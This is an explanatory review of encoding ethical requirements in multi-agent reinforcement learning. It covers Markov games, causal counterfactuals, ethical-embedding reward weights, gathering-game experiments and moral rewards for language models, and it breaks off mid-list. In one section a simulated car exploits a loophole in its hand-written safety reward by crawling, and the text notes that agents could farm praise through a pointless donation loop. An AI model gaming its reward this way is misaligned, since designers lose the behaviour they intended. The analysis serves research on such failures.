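# Encoding Ethical Constraints and Causal Models in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning

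## How several agents learn by reward, and where an ethical requirement can enter

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several artificial agents act in one environment and each learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) lists warehouse robots, self-driving cars and automated trading among its applications. The reward usually measures how well an agent does its own job, and it need not reflect how that job affects anyone else. Research on ethical constraints seeks to make such agents respect further requirements, for instance that they leave others enough to live on. Causal models are useful here because many of those requirements concern what an agent's action did to somebody, which cannot be determined from a reward total.

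### The shared store as a game

In a simple example, three agents live on apples. A and B gather apples from trees. C cannot gather and lives on a shared store, which starts each day with two apples, exactly what C needs. Each day, A and B simultaneously choose whether to take one apple from the store or leave it alone. Each receives an individual reward of 1 for taking an apple and 0 for leaving the store alone. C makes no choices and learns nothing. C goes hungry if at least one of them takes an apple.

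Researchers model situations like this as a Markov game, also called a stochastic game. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) describes it as the standard model for the theory of the field. A Markov game has a set of states and, for each agent, a set of actions. A transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that state s′ follows state s when the agents choose the joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ), and a function Rᵢ(s, a, s′) gives each agent i its reward. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the present state and joint action.

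Agents often see only part of the state. In a partially observable Markov game, each agent receives its own observation, which may be incomplete or noisy. For example, A, among the trees, may see the store but never see C. An agent's policy πᵢ gives the probability of each action given what the agent has observed so far, and a joint policy π = (π₁, …, πₙ) consists of one policy per agent.

An agent's return is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. What it tries to maximise is the expected return

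Uᵢ(π) = E[ rᵢ⁰ + γ rᵢ¹ + γ² rᵢ² + … ],

where rᵢᵗ is its reward at step t. If γ is 0.9 and A takes an apple every day for ever, A's return is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The whole joint policy π appears in the formula because what one agent earns generally depends on what the others do. There is usually no joint policy that is best for everyone at once, so the field works with equilibria. A joint policy π is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can gain by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs:

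Uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) ≤ Uᵢ(π) for every agent i and every alternative policy πᵢ′,

with π₋ᵢ standing for the policies of all agents except i. In the shared store the only Nash equilibrium has A and B taking every day, since taking pays 1 whatever the other one does. C goes hungry every day. The agents have learned their task perfectly, and an equilibrium promises nothing beyond that kind of stability.

### Neural networks and centralised training

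When there are few states, an agent can keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), the return it expects from choosing action a in state s and acting well afterwards. After each step it moves the entry towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward it has just received plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the next state. Tables quickly become impractical as the number of states grows. Albrecht and colleagues count 42,602 states for a game in which two agents collect two items on an 11-by-11 grid from fixed starting places, and about five billion on a 15-by-15 grid with random starting places.

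Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, a function with many adjustable parameters that generalises from states the agent has met to similar ones it has not. Training adjusts the parameters to shrink the squared gap between Q(s, a) and its target. In actor-critic methods, a second network, the actor, represents the policy, and the value network, the critic, evaluates the actor's choices. With methods of this kind, two agents in the five-billion-state game learned to collect all the items in about three hours on an ordinary processor, but three agents with three items learned to collect only some of them. In *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments*, Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues say that deep methods have achieved impressive results in approximating Nash equilibria but lack theoretical guarantees. A proof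 that every equilibrium of a game is ethical therefore doesn't, by itself, guarantee that networks trained on that game will behave ethically.

Designers also choose how much the agents may share. The most common arrangement is centralised training with decentralised execution. As Amato (2024) explains in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, training may use information that will be unavailable during execution, such as the full state, the other agents' policies or a joint value estimate. Once training ends, each agent acts on its own observations. A typical version trains one critic on the full state and joint action and then discards it, because only the actors choose actions. This helps with ethical requirements because the training signal can depend on whether C has eaten, even if A will never be able to see C. But after training, A can respect C's needs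 only to the extent that A's own observations give some indication of them.

### What changes when the others learn too

From A's side, B is part of the environment. What agent i experiences when it picks an action is the game's transition function averaged over the others' current policies:

Pᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) T(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ),

where the sum runs over everything the others might do. In the shared store this comes down to something very plain. If A leaves the store alone, the probability that C goes hungry equals the probability that B takes. Early in training B tries both actions about equally often, and A's restraint feeds C every other day. Later B has found out that taking pays, and the same restraint feeds C almost never. The rules of the game have stayed the same throughout, yet whatever A learned about its own restraint in the early days is now wrong.

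This drift undermines the usual convergence proofs for a single learner, which assume fixed transition probabilities. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists five desirable properties of a multi-agent learning method, including convergence, a guaranteed minimum payoff and good social welfare, and reports that no existing algorithm achieves all five in general games. Some of the difficulty is inherent. Under a widely used complexity assumption, Yorulmaz and colleagues proved that agents that learn without communicating or seeing one another's policies have no polynomial-time method for closely approximating even a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is a weaker condition than a Nash equilibrium. They also gave a slower method that does converge.

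Joint action also makes it hard to tell which agents contributed to a reward. Suppose three robots try to lift an apple together, two of them are strong enough to lift it without the third, and each receives a reward of 1. The third robot's useless effort is reinforced as much as the others' useful effort. An ethical penalty for a joint outcome causes the same problem, because an agent that did nothing wrong may learn to avoid whatever it was doing at the time.

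Agents can also settle on the worse of two equilibria. In Stag Hunt, two hunters who both go for the stag earn 4 each, and two who both go for hares earn 2 each. If they split, the hare hunter earns 3 and the stag hunter nothing. Both matching pairs are Nash equilibria. When two learners start by choosing at random, the stag earns each of them 2 on average and the hare 2.5, so each drifts towards hares, which makes the stag even worse for the other. A hunter does better with the stag only if its partner chooses the stag more than two times in three. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) builds a general warning on this structure: each system can match its own specification, including ethical values, while the group settles into a harmful arrangement. Checking agents one at a time therefore cannot establish that they behave acceptably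 together. The paper is a position paper that argues from examples, but for small games like these, simple arithmetic shows the point.

### The shared store as a causal model

A structural causal model consists of variables and equations. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) the variables fall into two groups: exogenous ones, whose values come from outside the model, and endogenous ones, each with an equation that determines its value from other variables. For one day at the shared store, let x be 1 if A takes and 0 if A leaves, let y be the same for B, and let h be 1 if C goes hungry. The equations are:

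- x = u
- y = v
- h = max(x, y), that is, C goes hungry if A takes or B takes.

The exogenous variables u and v stand for whatever settled the two choices that day, including any randomness in the agents' policies.

An intervention replaces one equation with a constant and leaves the others unchanged. Setting x to 0, written do(x = 0), turns the last equation into h = y. Suppose A and B each take independently on half of all days. C then goes hungry on three days in four, but on one day in two under do(x = 0).

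A counterfactual question concerns a particular case that has already happened. Suppose C went hungry yesterday and nobody saw who took from the store. Would C have eaten if A had left it alone? *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard three steps for answering such questions.

1. Abduction: use the evidence to update the exogenous variables. Three cases remain, each with probability one third: only A took, only B took, or both did.
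2. Action: apply do(x = 0).
3. Prediction: work out h again. C eats only in the case where A alone took, so the answer is yes with probability one third.

The intervention on its own gave C a one-in-two chance of eating. The counterfactual gives one in three, because C's hunger is itself evidence that B may have taken. If someone did see who took, the answers become certain:

| What happened | Did C go hungry? | If A had left the store alone | If B had left the store alone |
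|---|---|---|---|
| Neither took | No | C eats | C eats |
| Only A took | Yes | C eats | C goes hungry |
| Only B took | Yes | C goes hungry | C eats |
| Both took | Yes | C goes hungry | C goes hungry |

Under the simplest test of causation, A's taking caused the hunger if C would have eaten had A not taken. The bottom row, where both agents took, is awkward for this test because neither agent passes it, which would imply that nobody caused the hunger. *Causes and Explanations* contains a case of the same form, in which two arsonists drop matches and either match is enough to burn the forest down. Philosophers have proposed many repairs, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), decades of debate have cast doubt on every simple analysis of this kind.

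Unlike matches and forests, learning agents may respond to an intervention by changing their policies. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, therefore stress that it matters whether agents choose their policies before or after they know of the intervention. If A is forced to leave the store alone only after training has finished, B carries on as before. If A is forced to do so before training starts, B learns in a world where A never takes from the store, and in a richer game B could learn a quite different policy. The question "what if A had left the store alone?" therefore has two readings, and their answers need not agree. The link between causal models and games is otherwise fairly direct. Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025), in *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, give a systematic way to build a multi-agent game from a causal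 model, with each move in the game an intervention on an agent's variable.

### Values, norms and harms

In ordinary talk about ethical agents, people confuse values, norms and harms. A value is something to promote. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues define a moral value as a moral goal worth pursuing, such as beneficence, which in their experiments means keeping every member of a population alive. This sense of "value" is unrelated to the "value" of a state or action, which is its expected return. A norm requires or forbids something, often only in certain circumstances. A harm makes someone worse off.

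The shared store example shows that following a norm, avoiding harm and promoting beneficence are different requirements. If the norm is "do not empty the store" and A takes one apple while B takes none, everyone has kept the norm because one apple remains, but C still goes hungry. If the norm is "do not take from the store" and both A and B take an apple, A has broken the norm, but according to the table above, A's taking an apple leaves C no worse off. If A brought C some of its own apples, an action this small example leaves out, A would promote beneficence beyond what either norm requires. Whether A harms C by failing to bring them depends on the baseline of comparison, which is where most disputes about harm begin. A designer who wants one of these three requirements but encodes another will get agents that satisfy the wrong one.

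### Where the requirement can enter

An ethical requirement can enter such a system in four places. The reward is the most obvious. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) reports that researchers have modified the reward and the policy more often than other components. If the reward includes a penalty each time A takes an apple from the store, A will leave the store alone as long as the penalty exceeds 1, the value of the apple.

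A designer can instead leave the reward as it is and restrict the set of allowed policies, for example to joint policies under which C goes hungry on at most one day in ten. This limit applies to the agents' joint behavior and doesn't divide neatly between them. If A and B each independently caused C to go hungry on one day in ten, C would go hungry on 19 days in a hundred. To stay within the limit, each could cause it on only about one day in twenty.

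Restricting the set of allowed actions is more direct. A filter between A's policy and the store blocks "take" on any day when taking would leave C short. The filter works from the first day of training, before A has learned anything, but someone has to know in advance which actions to block.

Of the four places where an ethical requirement can enter, the causal model used to judge outcomes is the least visible. It is only partly a neutral description. According to *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011), the choice of variables is subjective, but once a modeller has chosen them, the world determines which equations among them are correct. A model of the store with no variable for C's hunger cannot represent that harm. Even with the right variables, the judgment depends heavily on the rule used to decide from the model who caused the harm. Suppose a designer fines an agent 2 whenever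 C goes hungry but would have eaten if that agent had not taken from the store. Taking alone now earns 1 − 2 = −1, so if B leaves the store alone, A does best to leave it alone too. But if B takes, A's taking makes no difference to C, so A pays no fine and does best to take. The game now has two deterministic Nash equilibria, one in which C always eats and one in which C never eats, and A and B both earn more in the second.

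## Adding an ethical reward and finding the weight it needs

Under the fine at the end of the last section, A and B could still settle on starving C. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2023) presents ethical embedding, a method meant to prevent such outcomes by design. It combines a game's two rewards, one for an agent's own task and one for ethical conduct, into a single reward. If this works, agents that respond only to reward do best by behaving ethically. The designer has to find the ethical weight, a single number that sets how much the ethical part counts.

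The method changes the environment because the designer may not control the agents. *Reinforcement Learning for Value Alignment* (Rodríguez Soto, 2023) places it in the tradition of mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with designing rules that lead self-interested players to produce the result the designer wants. A third party who receives the two rewards separately can train an agent to put its own task first, which is much harder to do with only the merged reward.

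### Three rewards and one weight

In the starting game, each agent has an individual reward R₀ for its own task, a normative reward Rₙ and an evaluative reward Rₚ. The normative reward is never positive and punishes the agent for breaking a moral requirement. The evaluative reward is never negative and goes to praiseworthy actions, including those beyond the call of duty. Their sum is the ethical reward, Rₑ = Rₙ + Rₚ, and the merged game pays each agent

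R₀ + w · Rₑ,

with the same ethical weight w for everyone. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues also require that the same action earn every agent the same ethical reward, and that no action earn praise and a penalty at once.

In the shared store, suppose Rₙ is −1 for taking an apple. Then w is the size of the penalty, and any w above 1 keeps each agent away from the store, whatever the other one does. The fine in the last section failed because it depended on both agents' choices. Here an agent's ethical reward may depend only on the state and its own action, so it cannot fail in that way.

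The target behaviour has a precise definition. Fix the policies of everyone except agent i. A policy for i is ethical if no alternative would bring i a higher normative return or a higher evaluative return:

Vₙ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = max Vₙ(ρ, π₋ᵢ) and Vₚ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = max Vₚ(ρ, π₋ᵢ),

where each V is an expected return and ρ ranges over all of i's policies. A policy is best-ethical if it also earns the most individual return among the ethical ones. In an ethical equilibrium every agent's policy is ethical given the others' policies, and in a best-ethical equilibrium every agent's policy is best-ethical.

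A best-ethical policy gives the ethical return lexicographic priority. If each pair lists the ethical return and then the individual return, an agent would choose (3, 5) over (3, 4), but it would also choose either of these over (2, 100). With a weighted sum, enough apples can outweigh an ethical loss at any fixed ethical weight w. But a finite game has only finitely many deterministic policies, so there is a largest individual gain g that an ethical lapse can bring and a smallest ethical loss d that it can cause. Any weight above g/d ensures that every lapse lowers the weighted sum. In the shared store, g and d are both 1.

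### The guarantee for several agents

With several learners, g and d depend on what the others do. The 2023 theorem avoids this dependence by requiring dominant policies, which are best for an agent whatever the others do. If every agent has a policy that is ethical however the others behave and always earns the highest individual return among ethical policies, then some finite weight makes that policy dominant in the merged game. Each agent can learn its policy alone, and that policy remains best while the others are still changing theirs.

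Dominance also makes the weight easier to compute. The method first fixes the other agents' policies arbitrarily and solves a single-agent problem for each agent, putting the ethical return first. It then fixes the others at the ethical policies from the first step and computes the smallest weight that keeps the remaining agent ethical. It repeats this for every agent and takes the largest weight.

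This procedure also requires that an agent be hardest to motivate when everyone else already behaves ethically. This fits cases like a child drowning in a shallow pond, where one rescuer is enough and each passer-by may hope that another will jump in. The condition can fail in tasks that need everyone's help. Suppose each hunter in the Stag Hunt from the last section gets an ethical reward of 1 for going after the stag. If the partner goes for the stag, the hunter will too, even with no ethical reward, because 4 beats 3. If the partner goes for hares, the stag yields w and the hare yields 2, so the hunter needs a weight above 2. A procedure that considers only well-behaved partners would accept almost any positive weight, and two learners could still end up hunting hares. The theorem guarantees that a sufficient weight exists in this game, but the procedure wouldn't find it.

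The guarantee also assumes that agents see the whole state and that their learning algorithm reliably finds the best policy. There is also no general way to check whether a game has the dominant policies the theorem requires. The authors leave that for future work and argue informally that their own test game has them.

### What a donation has to be worth

That test game is the Ethical Gathering Game. In the 2023 version, two agents collect regrowing apples on a 4-by-3 grid, and each needs ten to survive. When both reach for the same apple, the more efficient agent gets it. Agents can also put apples into a donation box or take them out. Donating an apple lowers an agent's individual reward by 1. If the agent has more apples than it needs and the box has room, the donation also earns an ethical reward of 0.7. An agent that takes from the box when it already has enough receives an ethical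 reward of −1.

Consider a moment when both agents have surplus apples, the box is partly full and no apples are nearby. Donating pays 0.7w − 1, taking from the box pays −w, and anything else pays 0. These payoffs are the same whatever the other agent does. In this single step, donating is worthwhile only if

0.7w − 1 > 0, that is, w > 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43.

The procedure returned higher weights: 2.2 when the box held one apple, 2.6 when it held five and 1.9 when it held fifteen. This is probably because a donation uses up a step. If the agent could use that step to pick up an apple worth 1 that a rival would otherwise get, donating would be better only if 0.7w − 1 > 1, which requires a weight above about 2.86. The two bounds are rough, but all the published weights discussed here for versions of this game fall between them.

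Both agents survived in 40% of 50 simulations without the ethical reward, and in every simulation with it, at all three box sizes. The ethical reward also reduced inequality. The Gini ratio, which is 0 when both agents hold the same number of apples and 1 when one agent holds them all, fell from 0.6 to between 0.08 and 0.28, and was lowest with the largest box. In another experiment, agents received the two rewards separately and learned with a lexicographic algorithm. Both survived when they put the ethical reward first, but only the efficient agent survived when they put their own apples first.

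### Searching for the weight in a larger game

The exact method quickly becomes impractical as the number of states grows. Even the 4-by-3 grid required replacing exact apple counts with four rough levels, which cut the number of states from more than five million to 18,432. In 2025, Mayoral-Macau and colleagues gave up the guarantee by replacing the exact calculations with deep learning, which let them use a version of the game with more than 10⁶⁴ states, where agents see only part of the state.

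Their version has five agents, a 15-apple box and a season of 500 steps. An agent needs 40 apples to survive and loses 1 from its individual reward for every step it spends below that threshold. Efficient agents succeed in 85% of their attempts to gather an apple and inefficient ones in 15%. One game has two efficient agents and another has four.

Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues first train a reference policy that shows how agents behave when the ethical reward comes first. No lexicographic deep-learning algorithm existed for several agents, so they wrote one, called MALPPO. It extends lexicographic PPO, a single-agent version of a widely used actor-critic method. In *Safety embedding* (2025), they explain how the single-agent version works. Each objective has its own loss, a number that training is meant to reduce, and the actor learns from a weighted sum of these losses. The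 weight on the ethical loss rises when that loss exceeds its recent average by more than a set tolerance, and falls otherwise. The tolerance starts high, so that the agent explores, and shrinks to zero. MALPPO adds a centralised critic that receives every agent's observations. In *Designing ethical environments using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, they report that MALPPO also adjusts its priorities with Lagrange multipliers, which penalise falling short of a higher-priority objective.

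The second step is a binary search for the smallest weight that produces equally ethical behaviour. To test a weight w, the authors train agents on R₀ + w · Rₑ with MAPPO, an ordinary algorithm that also has a centralised critic. They then compare the resulting joint policy π with the reference policy πᵣ. The weight passes if

| Σᵢ [ Vₑⁱ(π) − Vₑⁱ(πᵣ) ] | < 4,

where Vₑⁱ is agent i's ethical return and the sum runs over all five agents. The search starts with the interval from 0 to 10 and halves it until it is no wider than 0.2. The published start and end points fix the whole path:

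| Weight tested | Immediate gain from a donation, 0.7w − 1 | Two efficient agents | Four efficient agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.50 | passes | passes |
| 2.5 | 0.75 | passes | passes |
| 2.34375 | 0.64 | fails | not tested |
| 2.1875 | 0.53 | fails | not tested |
| 1.875 | 0.31 | fails | passes |
| 1.71875 | 0.20 | not tested | passes |
| 1.5625 | 0.09 | not tested | fails |
| 1.25 | −0.13 | fails | fails |

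The search found a weight of 2.5 for the game with two efficient agents and about 1.72 for the game with four. In both games the weight had to be clearly above 1.43. The gap is much larger in the first game, where two agents must feed three. Each efficient agent's ethical return under the reference policy is about 17.6 in that game, against 7.1 in the other. Donating more leaves less time for gathering, which would explain the higher weight.

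The decimals suggest more precision than the evidence supports, because each pass or fail comes from one training run and deep learning results can vary between runs. Binary search also requires every weight above the right one to pass, which the authors assume.

In the last step, new agents learn in the merged game. The authors trained them with IPPO, in which each agent learns independently with its own networks and no shared critic. The table gives the share of simulations in which all five agents survived:

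| Agents | Two efficient agents | Four efficient agents |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 100% | 99% |
| New agents with the ethical reward | 100% | 98% |
| Agents without the ethical reward | 10% | 66% |

The agents learned to share without any coordination during training, which is good evidence that the incentive works. It is weaker evidence for the authors' larger aim, an environment that makes agents ethical whatever algorithm they use, because MAPPO and IPPO are closely related. In the game with four efficient agents, everyone survived 66% of the time with no ethical reward, which is surprising because the authors describe both games as ones in which inefficient agents cannot survive without ethical help.

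Each game required seven training runs, one for the reference policy and six for the search. The reported total is 420 million training steps, which equals six search runs at their average of 70 million steps. It therefore seems to leave out the 80 million steps that MALPPO needed.

### What the test leaves out

A weight passes the test if the agents' ethical returns add up to roughly the right total. The total doesn't show who does the giving, and it shows even less about how the needy agents fare. In the game with four efficient agents, Mayoral-Macau and colleagues report returns for each agent, averaged over 2,000 simulations. Adding them up gives:

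| Return | Reference policy | New agents |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical, all five agents | 29.05 | 29.25 |
| Individual, the four efficient agents together | 75.10 | 78.50 |
| Individual, the inefficient agent | −7.93 | −18.10 |
| Individual, all five agents | 67.17 | 60.40 |

The new agents' ethical total almost matches the reference's, but the inefficient agent's individual return fell from −7.93 to −18.10, so it spent longer below the threshold, gathered fewer apples, or both. The authors observe that the efficient agents had learned to gather faster, leaving less for the inefficient ones. They also say that the new policies achieve better individual returns than the reference. This is true of the efficient agents as a group, but the population's total fell. The same thing happened to a lesser degree in the other game, where the total fell from 29.08 to 23.98.

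Comparing ethical returns agent by agent would not have revealed this. The inefficient agent's ethical return was 0.83 under the reference policy and 0 under the new one, well within the tolerance of 4. Ethical return measures whether agents donate and refrain from taking, and the worst-off agent had little to donate. Its individual return changed, but the test does not use that measure. The survival rate does not show the change either, because an agent that reaches 40 apples near the end of the season counts the same as one that gets there early. A designer who wants beneficence to include prompt help would have to add a check on the worst-off agent's individual return.

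### Too much weight

*Automated Ethical Design of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Environments* (Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons not to choose a weight of 10 as a precaution when 1.72 is enough: rewards may cost money to pay out, a designer should interfere no more than necessary, and very large rewards can destabilise deep learning until agents neglect their own tasks.

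Mayoral Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2024), in *An approximate process for designing ethical environments with multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained five agents at ethical weights of 0, 2.6 and 10 in a version of the game with a survival threshold of 15 apples. Everyone survived in all simulations at both positive weights and in none at weight 0. Going from 2.6 to 10 lowered all five agents' individual returns. One efficient agent's individual return fell from −138.02 to −164.65, and its ethical return also fell slightly, from 15.95 to 15.33. Results were mixed in a three-agent game, where the efficient agent did slightly better at weight 10 than at 2.8 but the two inefficient agents did worse. In the later binary search, too, weights of 5 and above reduced individual returns and raised ethical returns only marginally.

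The 2024 paper found its weight with algebra. Training at weight 10 gave the same efficient agent an individual return of −164.65 and an ethical return of 15.33, and training at weight 0 gave it −125.33 and −0.28. The two policies are equally good for this agent when

−164.65 + 15.33w = −125.33 − 0.28w,

which puts w at about 2.5, and the authors rounded up to 2.6. This is a clever shortcut, but it compares a world where everyone donates with a world where everyone hoards. A Nash equilibrium depends on a different comparison, namely what this agent would gain by hoarding while the others went on donating. The authors therefore had to train the agents again at 2.6 to see whether they would donate, and they did.

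The binary search accounts for six of the seven training runs, so a newer paper, *Safety embedding*, skips it and takes the weight that the lexicographic learner ends with. This shortcut failed in the paper's experiment, which has only one learner, a simulated car with one reward for progress and another for safety. The lexicographic learner reached its destination in 98.7% of episodes and ended with a safety weight of 5.7. A new car trained on the merged reward with that weight never crashed, but it drove at about 7.5 km/h and always ran out of time before reaching its destination.

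### Writing the ethical reward by hand

The car's problem came partly from the weight and partly from a loophole that the agent found in its hand-written safety reward. This reward included a penalty for driving below 20 km/h, which came to 0.35 per step at 10 km/h. But the car could earn up to 0.625 per step for keeping to the centre of the right-hand lane, which is easier at low speed. Crawling could therefore earn a surplus of up to 0.275 per step. The ethical weight of 5.7 raised that to about 1.6, while the reward for driving at top speed was 0.2. The authors plan to increase the penalty for slow driving.

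Ethical embedding offers no protection against such mistakes, because its guarantee covers only the step from the reward to the behaviour. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues assume that somebody has already supplied an ethical reward containing all the relevant moral knowledge, whether from a moral theory, a set of norms or some other source. They warn that agents will maximise a mistaken or malicious ethical reward just as readily as a good one, and they want an ethics expert to oversee any real application.

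The sizes of the praise and penalties also need to be chosen carefully. The 2023 paper includes a theorem that rescaling either one leaves the ethical equilibria unchanged, and it concludes that a donation could earn 2.34 instead of 0.7 with the same result. The theorem requires a single policy that earns the most praise possible and also the fewest penalties. The game's rules seem to break that condition once the box is full, because an agent with a surplus can then earn more praise only by first taking an apple out, which brings a penalty. With praise at 2.34 and the paper's discount factor of 0.8, taking an apple out and donating it straight back adds −1 + 0.8 × 2.34 ≈ 0.87 to the agent's ethical return. An agent that put ethics first would keep doing this for the rest of the game, helping nobody. With praise at 0.7, the same two steps reduce the return by 0.44, so the agent would leave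 a full box alone.

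## Deciding what the ethical reward should measure

Ethical embedding needs an ethical reward written in advance, like the designers' praise and penalties in the Ethical Gathering Game. Other researchers have based the reward on moral theories, principles of fair distribution, programs that compare arguments for and against each action, and data on people's preferences. The choice matters even in a game with two players and two actions.

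### Moral theories as formulas

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, wrote rewards based on three moral theories and tested them in three repeated games: the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and the Volunteer's Dilemma, where both players do worst if both defect. In each round, two players simultaneously cooperate or defect. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the payoffs are as follows. Mutual cooperation pays each of them 3 and mutual defection pays each of them 2. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 and leaves the other with 1. A selfish agent learns from its own payoff, R₁. The moral agents learn from one of these rewards instead, where R₂ is the opponent's payoff:

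- Utilitarian: R₁ + R₂.
- Deontological, meaning based on duties: −5 for defecting against an opponent who cooperated in the previous round, and 0 otherwise.
- Equality, treated as a virtue: 1 − |R₁ − R₂| / (R₁ + R₂).
- Kindness, also treated as a virtue: 5 for cooperating and 0 for defecting.

Apart from the deontological reward, which depends on the previous round, the rewards for a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma are:

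| Agent's move, opponent's move | Selfish | Utilitarian | Equality | Kindness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Cooperate, defect | 1 | 5 | 0.4 | 5 |
| Defect, cooperate | 4 | 5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Defect, defect | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Utilitarian and kind agents do best by cooperating, whatever the opponent does. An equality agent does best by matching its opponent, and it gets the same ethical reward for mutual defection as for mutual cooperation.

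Each pair of agents played each game for 10,000 rounds, repeated over 100 runs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, utilitarian, deontological and kind agents cooperated with one another in every run, and selfish opponents exploited them in every run. Two equality agents ended in mutual defection half the time. Equality agents also exploited the more cooperative types in 15–20% of runs, which Tennant and colleagues attribute to incomplete learning, because longer training slowly led to cooperation. The utilitarian, deontological and kind agents also cooperated with one another in the other two games. Selfish opponents exploited them less often there, in at most 57% of runs in the Volunteer's Dilemma and 43% in the Stag Hunt.

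The deontological agent cooperates with selfish opponents, which is odd because its rule covers only how it treats cooperators. After an opponent defects, both actions earn the agent 0, now and later. Its estimates all start at 0, so they stay tied, and its choice probably depends on how the program breaks ties. The 100% exploitation rate in the Prisoner's Dilemma is therefore weak evidence about the rule itself.

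Tennant and colleagues also scaled kindness to run from 0 to 1 and combined it with equality, giving equality a weight of β and kindness a weight of 1 − β. At β = 0.5, the agent behaved almost exactly like the kind one. Against a constant defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating earns 0.4β + (1 − β) and defecting earns β, so the agent should keep cooperating until β exceeds 0.625. In the experiments, too, only a very high weight on equality made the agent more defensive.

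Such formulas can reward different behaviour in another game. In the shared store, A and B receive rewards but C does not. A utilitarian reward that adds up the two learners' payoffs is therefore highest when they take both apples and leave C hungry. Suppose the designer also counts C's hunger as a loss of 3. The total is then 0 if neither takes an apple, −2 if one does and −1 if both do. If B takes one, A raises the total from −2 to −1 by taking the other, so two utilitarian agents can settle on both taking apples even though their rewards count C's hunger. The equality formula is undefined when neither takes an apple, because it divides zero by zero. A kindness reward for leaving the store alone works here, but only because the designer has already decided which action is kind.

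### When agents choose their partners

In a mixed population, agents with different moral rewards also affect whom the others meet. In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) put 16 agents in a population and let each choose a partner after seeing everyone's last move. Besides the selfish agent and the four moral types, they included four antisocial types, such as an agent rewarded for every defection. Each population contained eight agents of one type and one of each other type.

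Cooperation reached about 70% when utilitarian or kind agents formed the majority. It reached only about 60% with a deontological majority because those agents, although they almost always cooperated themselves, learned to choose partners who defect.

Agents in the experiment act at random 5% of the time, and half of those random moves are defections. Even an agent that has learned always to cooperate therefore loses an average of 0.025 × 5 = 0.125 moral reward per round when its partner cooperated last time. When its partner defected last time, it can't break the rule against defecting on a cooperator, so it loses nothing. Deontological agents often earned high moral reward but had the lowest game payoffs of any type, while the agents that exploited them did well. A designer who checked only the moral reward would have counted this as a success.

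Equality agents had a better effect on a selfish agent, which cooperated nearly 40% of the time among them, compared with about 10% among utilitarian agents in the second half of training. But the equality agents also cooperated only about 40% of the time, and much of the equality in their population came from mutual defection.

### Moral rewards for language models

The same rewards can train a language model to act in games. *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) used Gemma 2, a small open model with about two billion parameters. The prompt contained a payoff table, the previous moves, neutral names for the two actions and an instruction to aim for the highest score. The model learned from one of four rewards: its own payoffs, a utilitarian reward, a deontological penalty of 3, or its own payoffs combined with that penalty. Its opponent was either a fixed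 program that copied the model's last move or a second language model learning at the same time.

The model learned to defect when its reward was its own payoffs, and to cooperate when the reward was utilitarian or deontological. The utilitarian and deontological rewards also largely worked on models that had spent the first half of their training learning to defect. Results were similar with two learning models, though the utilitarian model and the one with the combined reward defected slightly more.

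Tennant and colleagues then tested the models on four other two-player games, with new names for the actions. The deontological model still almost never defected against a cooperator. After an opponent defected, it mostly defected in return, while the 2023 agent with the same rule kept cooperating, and both responses complied with that rule.

The utilitarian model generalised less well. It cooperated nearly all the time, even in a game where the highest total requires defection. It had apparently learned which action maximised the total in its training game instead of learning to compare totals. Training had also tied some of the behaviour to particular words. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the original action names, the model's behaviour changed.

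Newer work gives some evidence of wider transfer. *Pedagogical Games* reports that training on games with numerical payoffs and no moral language reduced a model's harmful actions in unrelated interactive environments by up to 35%. This happened only with repeated public goods games, in which members of a group decide how much to contribute to a shared pot. Training on two-player reciprocity games did not transfer, which suggests that the Prisoner's Dilemma is a poor choice of training game.

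Another approach is to train on written dilemmas. *MoralReason* (An and Du, 2026) used reinforcement learning to align a model's answers with a chosen moral framework, then tested the model on dilemmas it had not seen. The model's scores for the utilitarian, deontological and virtue frameworks add up to 1. Training raised the utilitarian score from 0.207 to 0.964 and the deontological score from 0.207 to 0.657. Training on virtue ethics was ineffective. The untrained model already favoured that framework, with a score of 0.586, and *MoralReason* suggests that this initial bias was the likely cause.

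### Principles of fair distribution

A reward can also measure how well an action distributes benefits across a whole society. Woodgate and Ajmeri (2025), in *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour*, present a method called PriENE that does this with three principles. If uᵢ is the well-being of agent i and μ is the average, the principles are:

- Utilitarianism: raise the total, Σ uᵢ.
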